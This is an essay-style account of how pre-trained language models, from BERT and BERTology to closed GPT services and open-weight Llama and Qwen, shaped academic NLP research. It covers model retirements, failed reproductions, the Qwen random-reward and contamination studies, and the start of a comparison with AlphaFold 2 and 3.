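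Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, dropped the separate network. Google researchers had tried fine-tuning a whole language model in 2015, but needed millions of documents from the same field to do it well. Howard and Ruder thought the idea was sound but that people didn't know how to train such models. If fine-tuning is too aggressive, the model loses what it learned in pre-training. To prevent this, they let the layers learn at different speeds and added them to the training one at a time, starting from the top. Their method, ULMFiT, made 18–24% fewer errors than the best earlier systems on most of six datasets. With 100 labelled film reviews, it did as well as a model trained from scratch on ten times as many.

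Google combined these pieces with the Transformer, more text and the masking trick. To test the masking trick, Devlin and his colleagues compared two versions of BERT-base, one trained with masking and one that could use only the words to the left. Both were trained on the same data, without the next-passage exercise. Using only the words to the left lowered the SQuAD score from 87.9 to 77.8, but accuracy on judging film reviews barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.1%. Context from both sides evidently matters much more for finding an answer in a passage than for judging whether a film review is positive.

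### From separate designs to one shared model

Before 2018, people usually built language systems out of separate parts. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning describes how one component worked out a sentence's structure, another looked for its meaning, and a third acted on the result. Neural networks had improved the parts, but researchers still trained a separate system for each task. Even ELMo's word representations were fed into one network for question answering and a different one for finding names in text.

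BERT made much of that design work unnecessary. For SQuAD, it needed only two lists of numbers as new parameters, one to find the start of the answer and one to find the end. Earlier systems had needed elaborate components to compare the question with the passage. Researchers who had specialised in such components now had to outperform a general model that anyone could download.

Many researchers tried to improve the model itself. RoBERTa, developed mainly at Meta, kept BERT's design but dropped the next-passage exercise and trained for longer on about ten times as much text, which was enough to match newer designs. Others changed which words to hide, or shrank the model. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than BERT-base and kept 96% of its performance. However, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) pointed out that the reported gains were often marginal and that tests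 of statistical significance were very rare. Just changing the order of the training examples could noticeably shift a fine-tuned BERT's score.

### BERTology

Other researchers wanted to know why BERT worked, and their field acquired the half-joking name "BERTology". Rogers and her co-authors, at the universities of Copenhagen and Massachusetts Lowell, reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT less than two years after its release.

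The studies relied mostly on a few techniques. In one, researchers gave BERT sentences with blanks and looked at how it filled them. Another used a probing classifier, a small program that predicts something about a sentence, such as which words are verbs, from BERT's internal numbers. If its predictions are accurate, the numbers must contain that information. Researchers also examined attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on every other.

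BERT learned a surprising amount of grammar. Researchers could reconstruct much of a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal numbers, most easily from those in the middle layers. It could match verbs to their subjects even in meaningless sentences. But it handled negation badly, and in one set of experiments its predictions stayed the same when experimenters shuffled the words or removed the subject. Rogers and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that BERT had learned more grammar than its tasks required and often didn't use it.

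Its knowledge of the world was similarly patchy. For some kinds of fact, BERT did about as well as systems that looked up answers in a database. It could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but it couldn't infer that a house is bigger than a person. It tended to guess that people with Italian-sounding names were Italian, even when they weren't. On several benchmarks it scored well by using shortcuts in the data, which makes the comparison with people on SQuAD less impressive.

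Much of the model also seemed redundant. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues found that many of BERT's attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, repeated the same few patterns. Switching some of them off raised scores by up to 3.2 percentage points. Other researchers removed 30–40% of BERT's weights without hurting its performance on later tasks.

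Probing is limited because a probe can find information that BERT never uses, and a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself. By 2020, some groups were deleting a kind of information from the model to see whether its predictions got worse, which is better evidence of what the model uses. Rogers and colleagues still concluded that the field had more questions than answers. They also doubted that anyone would build harder tests while the profession gave more credit for building models.

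BERTology was basic research on a company's model, and it required access to the model's internals. Researchers cannot read attention weights or remove grammatical information from a model they can use only through an API. Even with this access, academics found it hard to experiment with pre-training because such models were so large, as Rogers and colleagues noted. They mostly studied the finished model and had few ways to find out which training choices had shaped it.

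### What researchers said about the change

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers about how their field had changed over their careers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Eighteen worked in universities and eight in industry, and each interview lasted about an hour. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023. The team chose some interviewees for variety and found others through recommendations. They then sorted the transcripts by theme and checked the accounts against citations and wording in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers.

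Several interviewees described a cycle in which researchers rush to apply a breakthrough to every task they can think of, then look for flaws and alternatives when the easy results run out. One compared the period after BERT with computer vision after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to fine-tune the same network on a new dataset. Most interviewees looked down on such work, though it brings citations, and some had done it early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. It was also scientifically useful because it showed where an obvious idea failed.

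Benchmarks had shaped the field long before BERT. Older interviewees traced their rise to the 1990s and to DARPA, the US military research agency, which later made measurable progress a condition of its grants. Researchers had worked on labelling parts of speech for about 20 years, but a new benchmark might now last a few years or even months. Many felt that reviewers accepted a higher score as a result in itself and wanted a justification for anything else. Others defended benchmarks for bringing people together and ending the use of elegant methods that didn't work.

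Software contributed to the same shift. One interviewee remembered their group spending about 90% of its time reimplementing other people's papers. Shared libraries removed most of that work, and after BERT researchers could also use Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download and provides code to run them. Gururaja and colleagues call the result a "software lottery", in which an idea does well partly because the popular tools make it easy to try. The tools also spread mistakes. One interviewee had used a common evaluation script that was written for data in another format and inflated the scores without warning.

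The interviews are good evidence of what established researchers in America think about these changes, but weaker evidence of what caused them. Only one interviewee worked outside the United States. All had published at least three papers, so the sample leaves out beginners and most of those who gave up early. The interviewees were also looking back over decades just as ChatGPT was disrupting the field, which may have affected their memories.

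### Why the dependence was mild

Google controlled the original training run but very little after that, since researchers had the weights on their own machines. They could also train equivalents, because the BERT paper described the method in detail and named the training texts. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) lists AcademicBERT, CrammingBERT and MosaicBERT as attempts to match BERT's performance with more efficient training. It also presents ModernBERT, a full replacement for BERT from the small companies Answer.AI and LightOn, with co-authors at Johns Hopkins University, Nvidia and Hugging Face.

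ModernBERT-base is slightly larger than BERT-base, at 149 million parameters, but its makers trained it on 2 trillion tokens, including computer code. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT. In their tests it scored 88.4 on GLUE against 84.7 for BERT-base, and 56.4 against 41.2 on a code-search test. They also released the intermediate versions from the training run, which BERTologists had lacked, so others can study how the model developed. ModernBERT is stronger evidence that the field can do without Google than that universities can do without industry, because most of the work still happened in companies and a French telecoms firm, Orange, provided the computing.

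Models of this type are still heavily used, although chatbots get most of the attention. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in January 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 142 million downloads that month, according to Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* (2026). It is a small text-comparison model built on MiniLM, one of the compressed relatives of BERT that Rogers and colleagues listed. The number of people using it is certainly much lower, because download counts include automatic retrievals by other software, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning From the Best*.

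Recent guides also recommend encoder-only models. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls them "still the right choice" when the output is a label, a stretch of the input or a search score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises researchers to start with small, open models, and gives BERT as the well-known example of an encoder. A sociologist can use such a model to classify a million newspaper articles on a single graphics card, without paying a company for each one.

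### Whether one shared model narrowed the field

In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology cited BERT. Gururaja and colleagues found only two other papers that had ever passed 20% in a single year. The Transformer paper reached 27%, also in 2021, and GloVe, a set of word vectors from Stanford, reached 21% in 2019. A gap this wide suggests an unusual concentration on one model, although many authors cite BERT without using it. Some interviewees spoke of a "monoculture". One complained that when a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned", and another complained that an unorthodox paper was sure to get bad reviews.

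One argument for shared models and tools is that they let far more people take part. Interviewees said that new students used to need about six months to get started and now needed a few weeks, and that beginners could get state-of-the-art results within an hour. Most also thought that common tools had made it easier for researchers to check and reuse one another's work. The number of people publishing in the field was already growing fast before BERT, so the model doesn't account for all of the newcomers, but it let small groups do work that they couldn't have afforded to start from scratch.

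The evidence that BERT narrowed language research is strongest for methods. Researchers fine-tuned the same few models and wrote less of their own code, and anyone with a different approach had to compete against years of shared engineering. The evidence is weaker for research questions, since BERT also gave rise to the study of what such models learn. Google's ownership does not explain much of the narrowing. People chose BERT because it was free, worked well and came with good software, and an equally good model from a university would probably have had much the same effect. A university model would also have done little for the linguists one interviewee remembered, who left NLP because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning.

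## GPT, Llama and Qwen as instruments of university research

Anyone could download BERT and keep it, but OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, stayed on OpenAI's computers, and researchers had to pay to send it requests. Many of them saw the consequences only on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about those years for an oral history published in 2025.

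### Projects that ChatGPT made redundant

Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), told Quanta that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that scientists often lose a project to a faster rival, but ChatGPT ended entire types of research. Chris Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, had a similar experience two years earlier, when he got early access to GPT-3 and work that had taken a PhD student five years seemed like it would take a month.

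EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, met a week after ChatGPT's launch, and people there asked whether it would be the last. Some PhD students formed support groups. Those well into a dissertation often had to change direction because the only work left on their topic was applying the language model, according to Liam Dugan, a student at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI company Hugging Face dismissed some of its researchers and told the others to build base models or turn them into chatbots. Researchers there had mostly chosen their own subjects until then, said Nazneen Rajani, who worked at the company.

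Christopher Potts, who chairs linguistics at Stanford, used to work a lot on whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. Potts said the field now treats such questions as peripheral and concentrates on generating text. This oral history draws on the memories of a small group, several of whom have since moved to AI companies. Researchers whose work changed little are less likely to appear in an oral history.

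### The precedent of 2005

Machine translation researchers had been through something similar. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 workshop talk by Franz Och of Google. Och showed that Google's translation system kept improving as its training text grew to well over a trillion words, and that it beat earlier systems by a huge margin. One of the paper's four authors, who attended, remembers professors worrying about their grant applications and students about their unfinished dissertations.

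Commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly in 2013. Computers had become cheaper, and KenLM, an efficient free program, let researchers train very large models on them. The companies had also slowed down, because each further step in quality required twice as much text and they could find quicker gains elsewhere. Saphra and her co-authors conclude that gaps in scale are temporary and that researchers can work to close them.

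But eight years is longer than most PhDs take, and the academics caught up only after the leader's advantage had stopped growing. Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that the compute used for large language models is growing much faster than chips are improving. While that continues, cheaper hardware won't close the gap.

They make a stronger case for working on problems that don't require catching up. In 2023, machine translation was impossible for the vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages because they had too little text to learn from. Even in a widely spoken language, translation may not be enough. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gave Quanta the example of a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie, which means little to most people in India even when translated literally into Hindi.

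Measuring performance is another lasting problem, and universities can study it without a giant computer. The remaining errors get harder to spot as systems improve, and people who compare answers tend to reward fluency over accuracy. Test questions also leak into training text, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

Saphra and her co-authors also draw a less comforting lesson from the same period. Academics spent years building grammar into translation systems, and Google tried the promising ideas at full scale, but its statistical system still relied on a table of phrases when Google replaced it with a neural network in 2016.

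### How much research runs on closed models

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how far language research now relies on company models. They analysed the 74,029 papers with usable text among those from 2018 onwards in the ACL Anthology as of 24 June 2026. They gave each paper, without its bibliography, to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and told it to list every model run for the paper, with a supporting quotation. They did not count models that a paper only cites, so this is a stricter measure than BERT's share of citations. Gemma returned 689,588 mentions. The researchers then used fixed rules to merge different spellings and sort the models into closed models, open-weight models and older pre-trained models from the BERT era.

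To check the results, the team compared 425 of the extracted models, from 100 papers, with the original documents and found that 94.6% were right. They also repeated the whole extraction with a second open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with the first 96.7% of the time. The manual check covered models the program had listed, so it reveals less about models the program missed. The two language models may also overlook the same things.

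The share of papers at the three main conferences that used a BERT-era model fell from 82% in 2023 to 31% in the first half of 2026. The share using a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic rose from 33% to 62% in one year, then levelled off at 65%. The share using open-weight models, which researchers can download, rose from 23% to 88%. Many papers therefore use both kinds, and almost all the growth since 2024 has been in open-weight models.

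In the whole archive, 20,575 papers used at least one closed model from the three companies, which is 27.8% of all papers since 2018 and nearly half of those since 2023. Of those 20,575 papers, 95% used OpenAI's models, almost four times as many as used Google's closed models. Much of what researchers have learned about "large language models" from closed systems is therefore about OpenAI's products.

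Dong and his co-authors then looked up what had happened to those models. By June 2026, 14,723 of the papers (71.6%) had used at least one version that its owner had since deprecated. A deprecated model has an announced retirement but may still run, so some of these experiments could still be repeated. For 7,067 papers (34.3%), at least one version had been shut down, and nobody can repeat that part of the work through an official service. For 1,348 papers (6.6%), every closed model they had used from the three companies had been shut down.

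Those figures are already out of date. More papers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o than any other models, at about 6,500 each. The last versions of GPT-4 were due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and by mid-November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements. The same list gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for the remaining text versions of GPT-4o, and 11 December 2026 for GPT-5, which is only 16 months old. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, but its notice for GPT-4o, dated 14 October, gives only three. When a model shuts down, the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it shut down too. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by asking OpenAI's sales team.

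A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment must also know which version of the model to use. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models name an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Most of the others give a family name like "GPT-4", or just "ChatGPT". Dong and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they left out names they couldn't match to a dated release. But they also applied a family's retirement dates to mentions that gave only the family name, and companies don't always retire all versions in a family together. OpenAI shut down one version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and kept another running until October. Some papers in the count of 7,067 may have used a version that was still running in June.

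Governments can also cut off access to a model, as the US government temporarily did with Anthropic's Fable in 2026. Safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI block some requests about biology and chemistry, and Dong et al. point out that such filters can stop legitimate research.

### Differences by country and wealth

Model choice varies a good deal between countries. The table gives the percentage of papers from 2023 to mid-2026 that used each type of model, with papers by international teams divided among the authors' countries.

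| Country or region | Closed | Open-weight | BERT-era |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.5 | 68.3 | 51.1 |
| United States | 56.4 | 56.5 | 55.6 |
| Hong Kong | 61.1 | 74.3 | 44.8 |
| Germany | 33.6 | 43.2 | 62.6 |
| France | 24.9 | 33.8 | 61.1 |
| India | 32.2 | 38.7 | 68.0 |
| Brazil | 29.0 | 23.4 | 50.5 |
| Bangladesh | 23.7 | 31.4 | 80.3 |

Richer countries use more open-weight models. In 2025, a ten-percentage-point higher share of open-weight models was associated with a GDP per person about 32% higher, while a ten-point higher share of BERT-era models was associated with a GDP per person 26% lower. The link was weaker for closed models, and in 2025 it wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason is that an open-weight model needs a powerful graphics card, which limits how much free weights equalise access, whereas a paid service needs only an internet connection and a small budget.

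BERT-era models are still the most common type in all seven European countries among the twenty that publish most. German and French groups can presumably afford graphics cards, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. These groups may work on other problems, or publish more in places where older methods are still normal.

Access has spread since 2021, when a handful of institutions accounted for nearly all papers using closed models. By 2026, these papers were distributed across institutions almost as evenly as papers using BERT-era models. Use of open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters remains the most concentrated.

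### Trying to repeat the experiments

For *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published experiments with language models. They started with 85 papers reporting such experiments from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five of the 18 could be run. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range of 95% of their own results.

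The team could not fully reproduce any of the five studies. It partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce the other three. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, because the team never got as far as testing the results of the other 80.

The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating computer programs from one language to another. The original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs written in Python, whereas Angermeir and colleagues got between about 46% and 55%. The paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so Angermeir's team had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, and nobody can now tell which of these differences lowered the score. In another study, which looked for security flaws in code, one measure of accuracy varied between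 50% and 82% across identical runs, so a single published figure for such a test means very little.

Retired models stopped at least four of the 18 attempts, but the papers' authors caused more of the problems. For 50 of the 85 papers, the code or data was missing or too incomplete to use. Half of the papers with a badge certifying reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later. Researchers could fix these problems with better habits, but they can't restore a model that OpenAI has shut down.

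### Llama and Qwen

Researchers can keep their own copies of open-weight models, so they don't lose access if a company shuts a model down. According to Dong and colleagues, 22,883 papers used at least one open-weight model, slightly more than used a closed one. Meta's models, mainly Llama, appear in 15,126 of them and Alibaba's Qwen in 8,788, followed by models from Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. Most researchers choose small versions. The median size is 8 billion parameters, which fits on one good graphics card.

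Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. If Qwen answers a maths problem correctly, they can't look up whether that problem and its solution were in the training data. This matters a lot when hundreds of research groups use the same model to test a general idea, as they did with Qwen and reinforcement learning.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In the version many laboratories now use to improve mathematical reasoning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling. Training then makes the words in the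 above-average answers more likely and those in the others less likely.

If the program assigns rewards by coin toss, right and wrong answers have the same expected score, so one would expect the model to learn nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular test. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with different kinds of reward.

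| Which answers earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with a result in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain that correct ones did, but scores for Llama and Ai2's OLMo 2 mostly stayed flat or fell. Shao and her co-authors then tested two methods that other groups had recently published, one of which trained on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, not on other models. Their paper lists about ten studies that had drawn conclusions mainly or only from Qwen, which had become the standard choice because it was free and good at mathematics. Some of those studies may have presented findings that apply only to Qwen as findings about language models in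 general.

The team's explanation is that the training apparently made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use a helpful method more often, without teaching it any new mathematics. Before the training, the model wrote out its reasoning as computer code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards that ignored correctness, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more.

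In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each update can change a word's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. With random rewards, clipping on average slightly lowers a word's probability once it has passed the upper limit and slightly raises it once it has fallen below the lower one. A word that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel out. A word that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward effect remains, and the model becomes even more likely to write what it already tended to write.

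### Memory, ability or method

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested their suspicion that Qwen had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from a test published after its training. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500.

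They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. This test is slightly less decisive than it looks, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways, such as their ten-step calculations and long decimals. But the memorisation is well established, and it undermines any study that tested Qwen on MATH-500.

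Part of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and his colleagues found that the base model did much worse with the official chat format, and that training with random rewards raised its score to roughly the level it reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and also found discrepancies.

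Later papers support both sides. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's layers and also attributes the gains to stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives more weight to the model's strength, since a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the question as open, partly because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping settings.

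The most informative recent experiment used OLMo 2, because Ai2 publishes its training data and copies of the model saved at many points during training. Shao and her co-authors had hoped somebody would use this openness to find out where such habits come from. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. One came from the end of its main pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens later, when Ai2 had switched to a smaller, selected body of text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

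When both copies learned from answers that the later copy had written, the later copy gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With the earlier copy's answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the copies must come from what the later one had learned from about 0.1% more text. Memorised test questions can't explain gains on new problems, so contamination is not the whole explanation. But the results varied widely between runs. In one of the 16 runs on the earlier copy's answers, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80%, while the average final score for those runs was 18%.

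Outsiders could not have done this experiment with Qwen, because it requires copies of the model saved partway through training, and they have only the final weights. They have had to infer from the model's behaviour what Alibaba could look up in its files.

### Fully open models

Ai2 started planning its own model soon after ChatGPT appeared. Beltagy compared such models to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as something expensive that a field must build to make progress. Ai2 released the first OLMo model in 2024. Marin, a project led from Stanford, develops its models in public, including the experiments that fail. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

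Fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus are large enough for most academic work, where the typical open-weight model has 8 billion parameters. They fall short mainly because they are trained on less data. Alibaba trained Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the 15 trillion used for Apertus and more than nine times the number used in OLMo 2 7B's main pre-training. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, compared with 41.6% for the general version of Qwen2.5 at the same size, though Qwen's score probably includes some memorised answers. Newer versions of OLMo have narrowed the gap with open-weight models of similar size. Fully open models can replace Llama or Qwen in many experiments, but none comes near the best closed models, so they can't replace GPT-6.

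They also depend on a small number of people whom companies want to hire. 张 (Zhang)'s July 2026 article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top American professors leave in large numbers for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"), relays a report by The Information that Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford professor whose PhD student developed Marin 32B, had just joined Meta. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, warned in the same report that such departures weaken Western open models against Chinese ones.

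Companies that supply open weights are keeping more of their models closed. Alibaba offers its top series, Qwen-Max, only as a service, but still releases smaller models such as the one Dong and his colleagues used for their second extraction. Wallstreetcn reported in July 2026 that Meta had launched its first paid large model. Meta could still publish the weights of a model it sells access to, but a company that charges for its best model has less reason to give it away. Researchers will keep the Llama and Qwen files they already have, but they can't assume that future releases will be as close to the state of the art.

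### Closed models as an object of study

Researchers still have reason to study closed models, because hundreds of millions of people use them. If a new version of ChatGPT gives bad medical advice or treats speakers of some dialects unfairly, an experiment on OLMo won't reveal it. Dong and colleagues accept this. They write that the newest model is "the object of study" for a paper that examines a newly released system, and that some of the papers in their count of shut-down models reflect how quickly researchers examine new technology.

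Researchers have argued about research on companies' language models since GPT-3, when critics called it "API science". Sam Bowman, then at New York University and now at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that for a while people frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3. Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the BERTology review, dropped plans for a new benchmark because she saw finding out what GPT-3 could do as "product testing for free". McCoy thinks that researchers studying what AI systems can do should use ones whose training data is available, and that the field has become "more 'LLM-ologists' than scientists". Ellie Pavlick, who works at both Brown University and Google DeepMind, admits to studying language models for their own sake, but sees no way to understand language without considering what these models do.

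The objection to closed models is weakest when a paper makes a claim about a particular product at a particular time. Such a finding can remain true and useful after the product has gone, much as an old opinion poll does. The objection is much stronger when a paper tests GPT-4 and draws a conclusion about language models in general, because *Spurious Rewards* showed that such generalizations can be badly wrong even when anyone can download the model. Many papers also use a closed model as a tool, to label data or grade other models' answers. An open-weight model might have worked for these tasks, and the argument about studying new systems doesn't apply to them. Dong and his co-authors did not separate these uses, so nobody knows how many of the 20,575 papers needed a closed model.

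Dong and his colleagues suggest that researchers who do use a closed model should report its exact version, how they accessed it, whether it has a retirement date and what it cost. Researchers should also say what others can do once the model is gone. They could publish all of its answers, so that readers can check the analysis even if they can't repeat the experiment, or name an open-weight substitute and report how well it does. None of the four existing checklists that Dong and his colleagues compared with their own, including those of the ACL and NeurIPS, has an item on such a plan.

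## AlphaFold from open release to restricted access

DeepMind made AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, free to download in July 2021. For the first six months after AlphaFold 3's release in 2024, biologists could use it only through a website, which initially limited them to ten predictions a day. Because both versions came from the same laboratory, they allow a closer comparison of the effects of access than BERT and GPT-3, which came from different companies and did different things.

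### Protein folding and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions with known sequences. Even for human proteins, experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*.

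Researchers had tried since the 1970s to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, but the calculations required too much computation and were too imprecise even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for evolutionary clues by comparing a protein with related proteins in other species.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested both approaches. Every two years, the organisers collect structures that experimenters have just solved but not yet made public. They give the teams only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The teams cannot look up the answers, so CASP avoids the problem that MATH-500 had with Qwen. According to the review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, predictions improved slowly until 2016,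 and the hardest proteins remained out of reach.

DeepMind first entered CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. CASP ranks teams by adding up how far each one scores above the average on each protein. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that the first AlphaFold scored 52.8 on the hardest group of proteins, against 36.6 for the runner-up. For the next contest, CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind built a completely different system, AlphaFold 2. It scored 244.0 overall, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

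A more concrete measure is the distance between each residue's predicted and actual positions, in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Jumper and his colleagues overlaid the two structures, dropped the worst-fitting 5% of residues, and took the square root of the average squared distance for the rest, which gives large errors more weight. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

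The contest had only 87 targets (proteins or parts of proteins), so DeepMind also tested AlphaFold on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative in the training data. The median error rose to 1.46 Å on these whole chains, in which a small mistake about how two parts fit together displaces many residues.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

Given a protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often comes with a change at the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together. Two columns that vary together therefore suggest that the two positions are close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. The program also looks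 up the structures of a few related proteins, if any are known.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 pairs. In each of 48 blocks, the network multiplies features of two columns within each row of the alignment and adds up the products over all rows, which detects positions that change together. It uses the totals to update the pair table. The pair table then influences which residues the network compares when it next processes the alignment.

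The pair table has to describe something that can exist in three-dimensional space. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The Evoformer updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and repeats this with every other residue in place of B. It can therefore learn what makes a set of distances consistent without a fixed rule to enforce it.

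Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates them step by step. It does not keep neighbouring pieces linked, because moving one piece of an intact chain would drag the others along. A small network then predicts the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs impossible bonds, but this does not make the structure more accurate.

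AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back into the network and repeats the process, which Jumper and his colleagues call recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks gave them 192 intermediate structures, which showed how a prediction developed. The network reached the right shape for LmrP, a bacterial protein, within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly all the layers.

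During training, the network's error was the average distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms, measured after lining up the two structures at each residue in turn. Distances were capped so that a few distant atoms didn't dominate. The network also had to fill in residues hidden in the sequence alignment, an exercise that Jumper and his co-authors took from BERT.

Experimental structures were scarce, so DeepMind used the network itself to make more training data. A first version predicted about 356,000 protein structures that nobody had solved. DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions, then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from this set and 25% from experiments. The second network was given only cropped chains and a sample of the related sequences, so it had to predict the same structures from less information, and its accuracy improved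 considerably.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its predicted structure is, so biologists can ignore the doubtful parts. Its predictions are much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein gets its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

### What came from public science and what DeepMind added

Every experimental structure DeepMind used for training came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit the structures they solve. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of this experimental work. The related protein sequences came from public collections such as UniRef and MGnify, and academic groups developed most of the programs that searched them.

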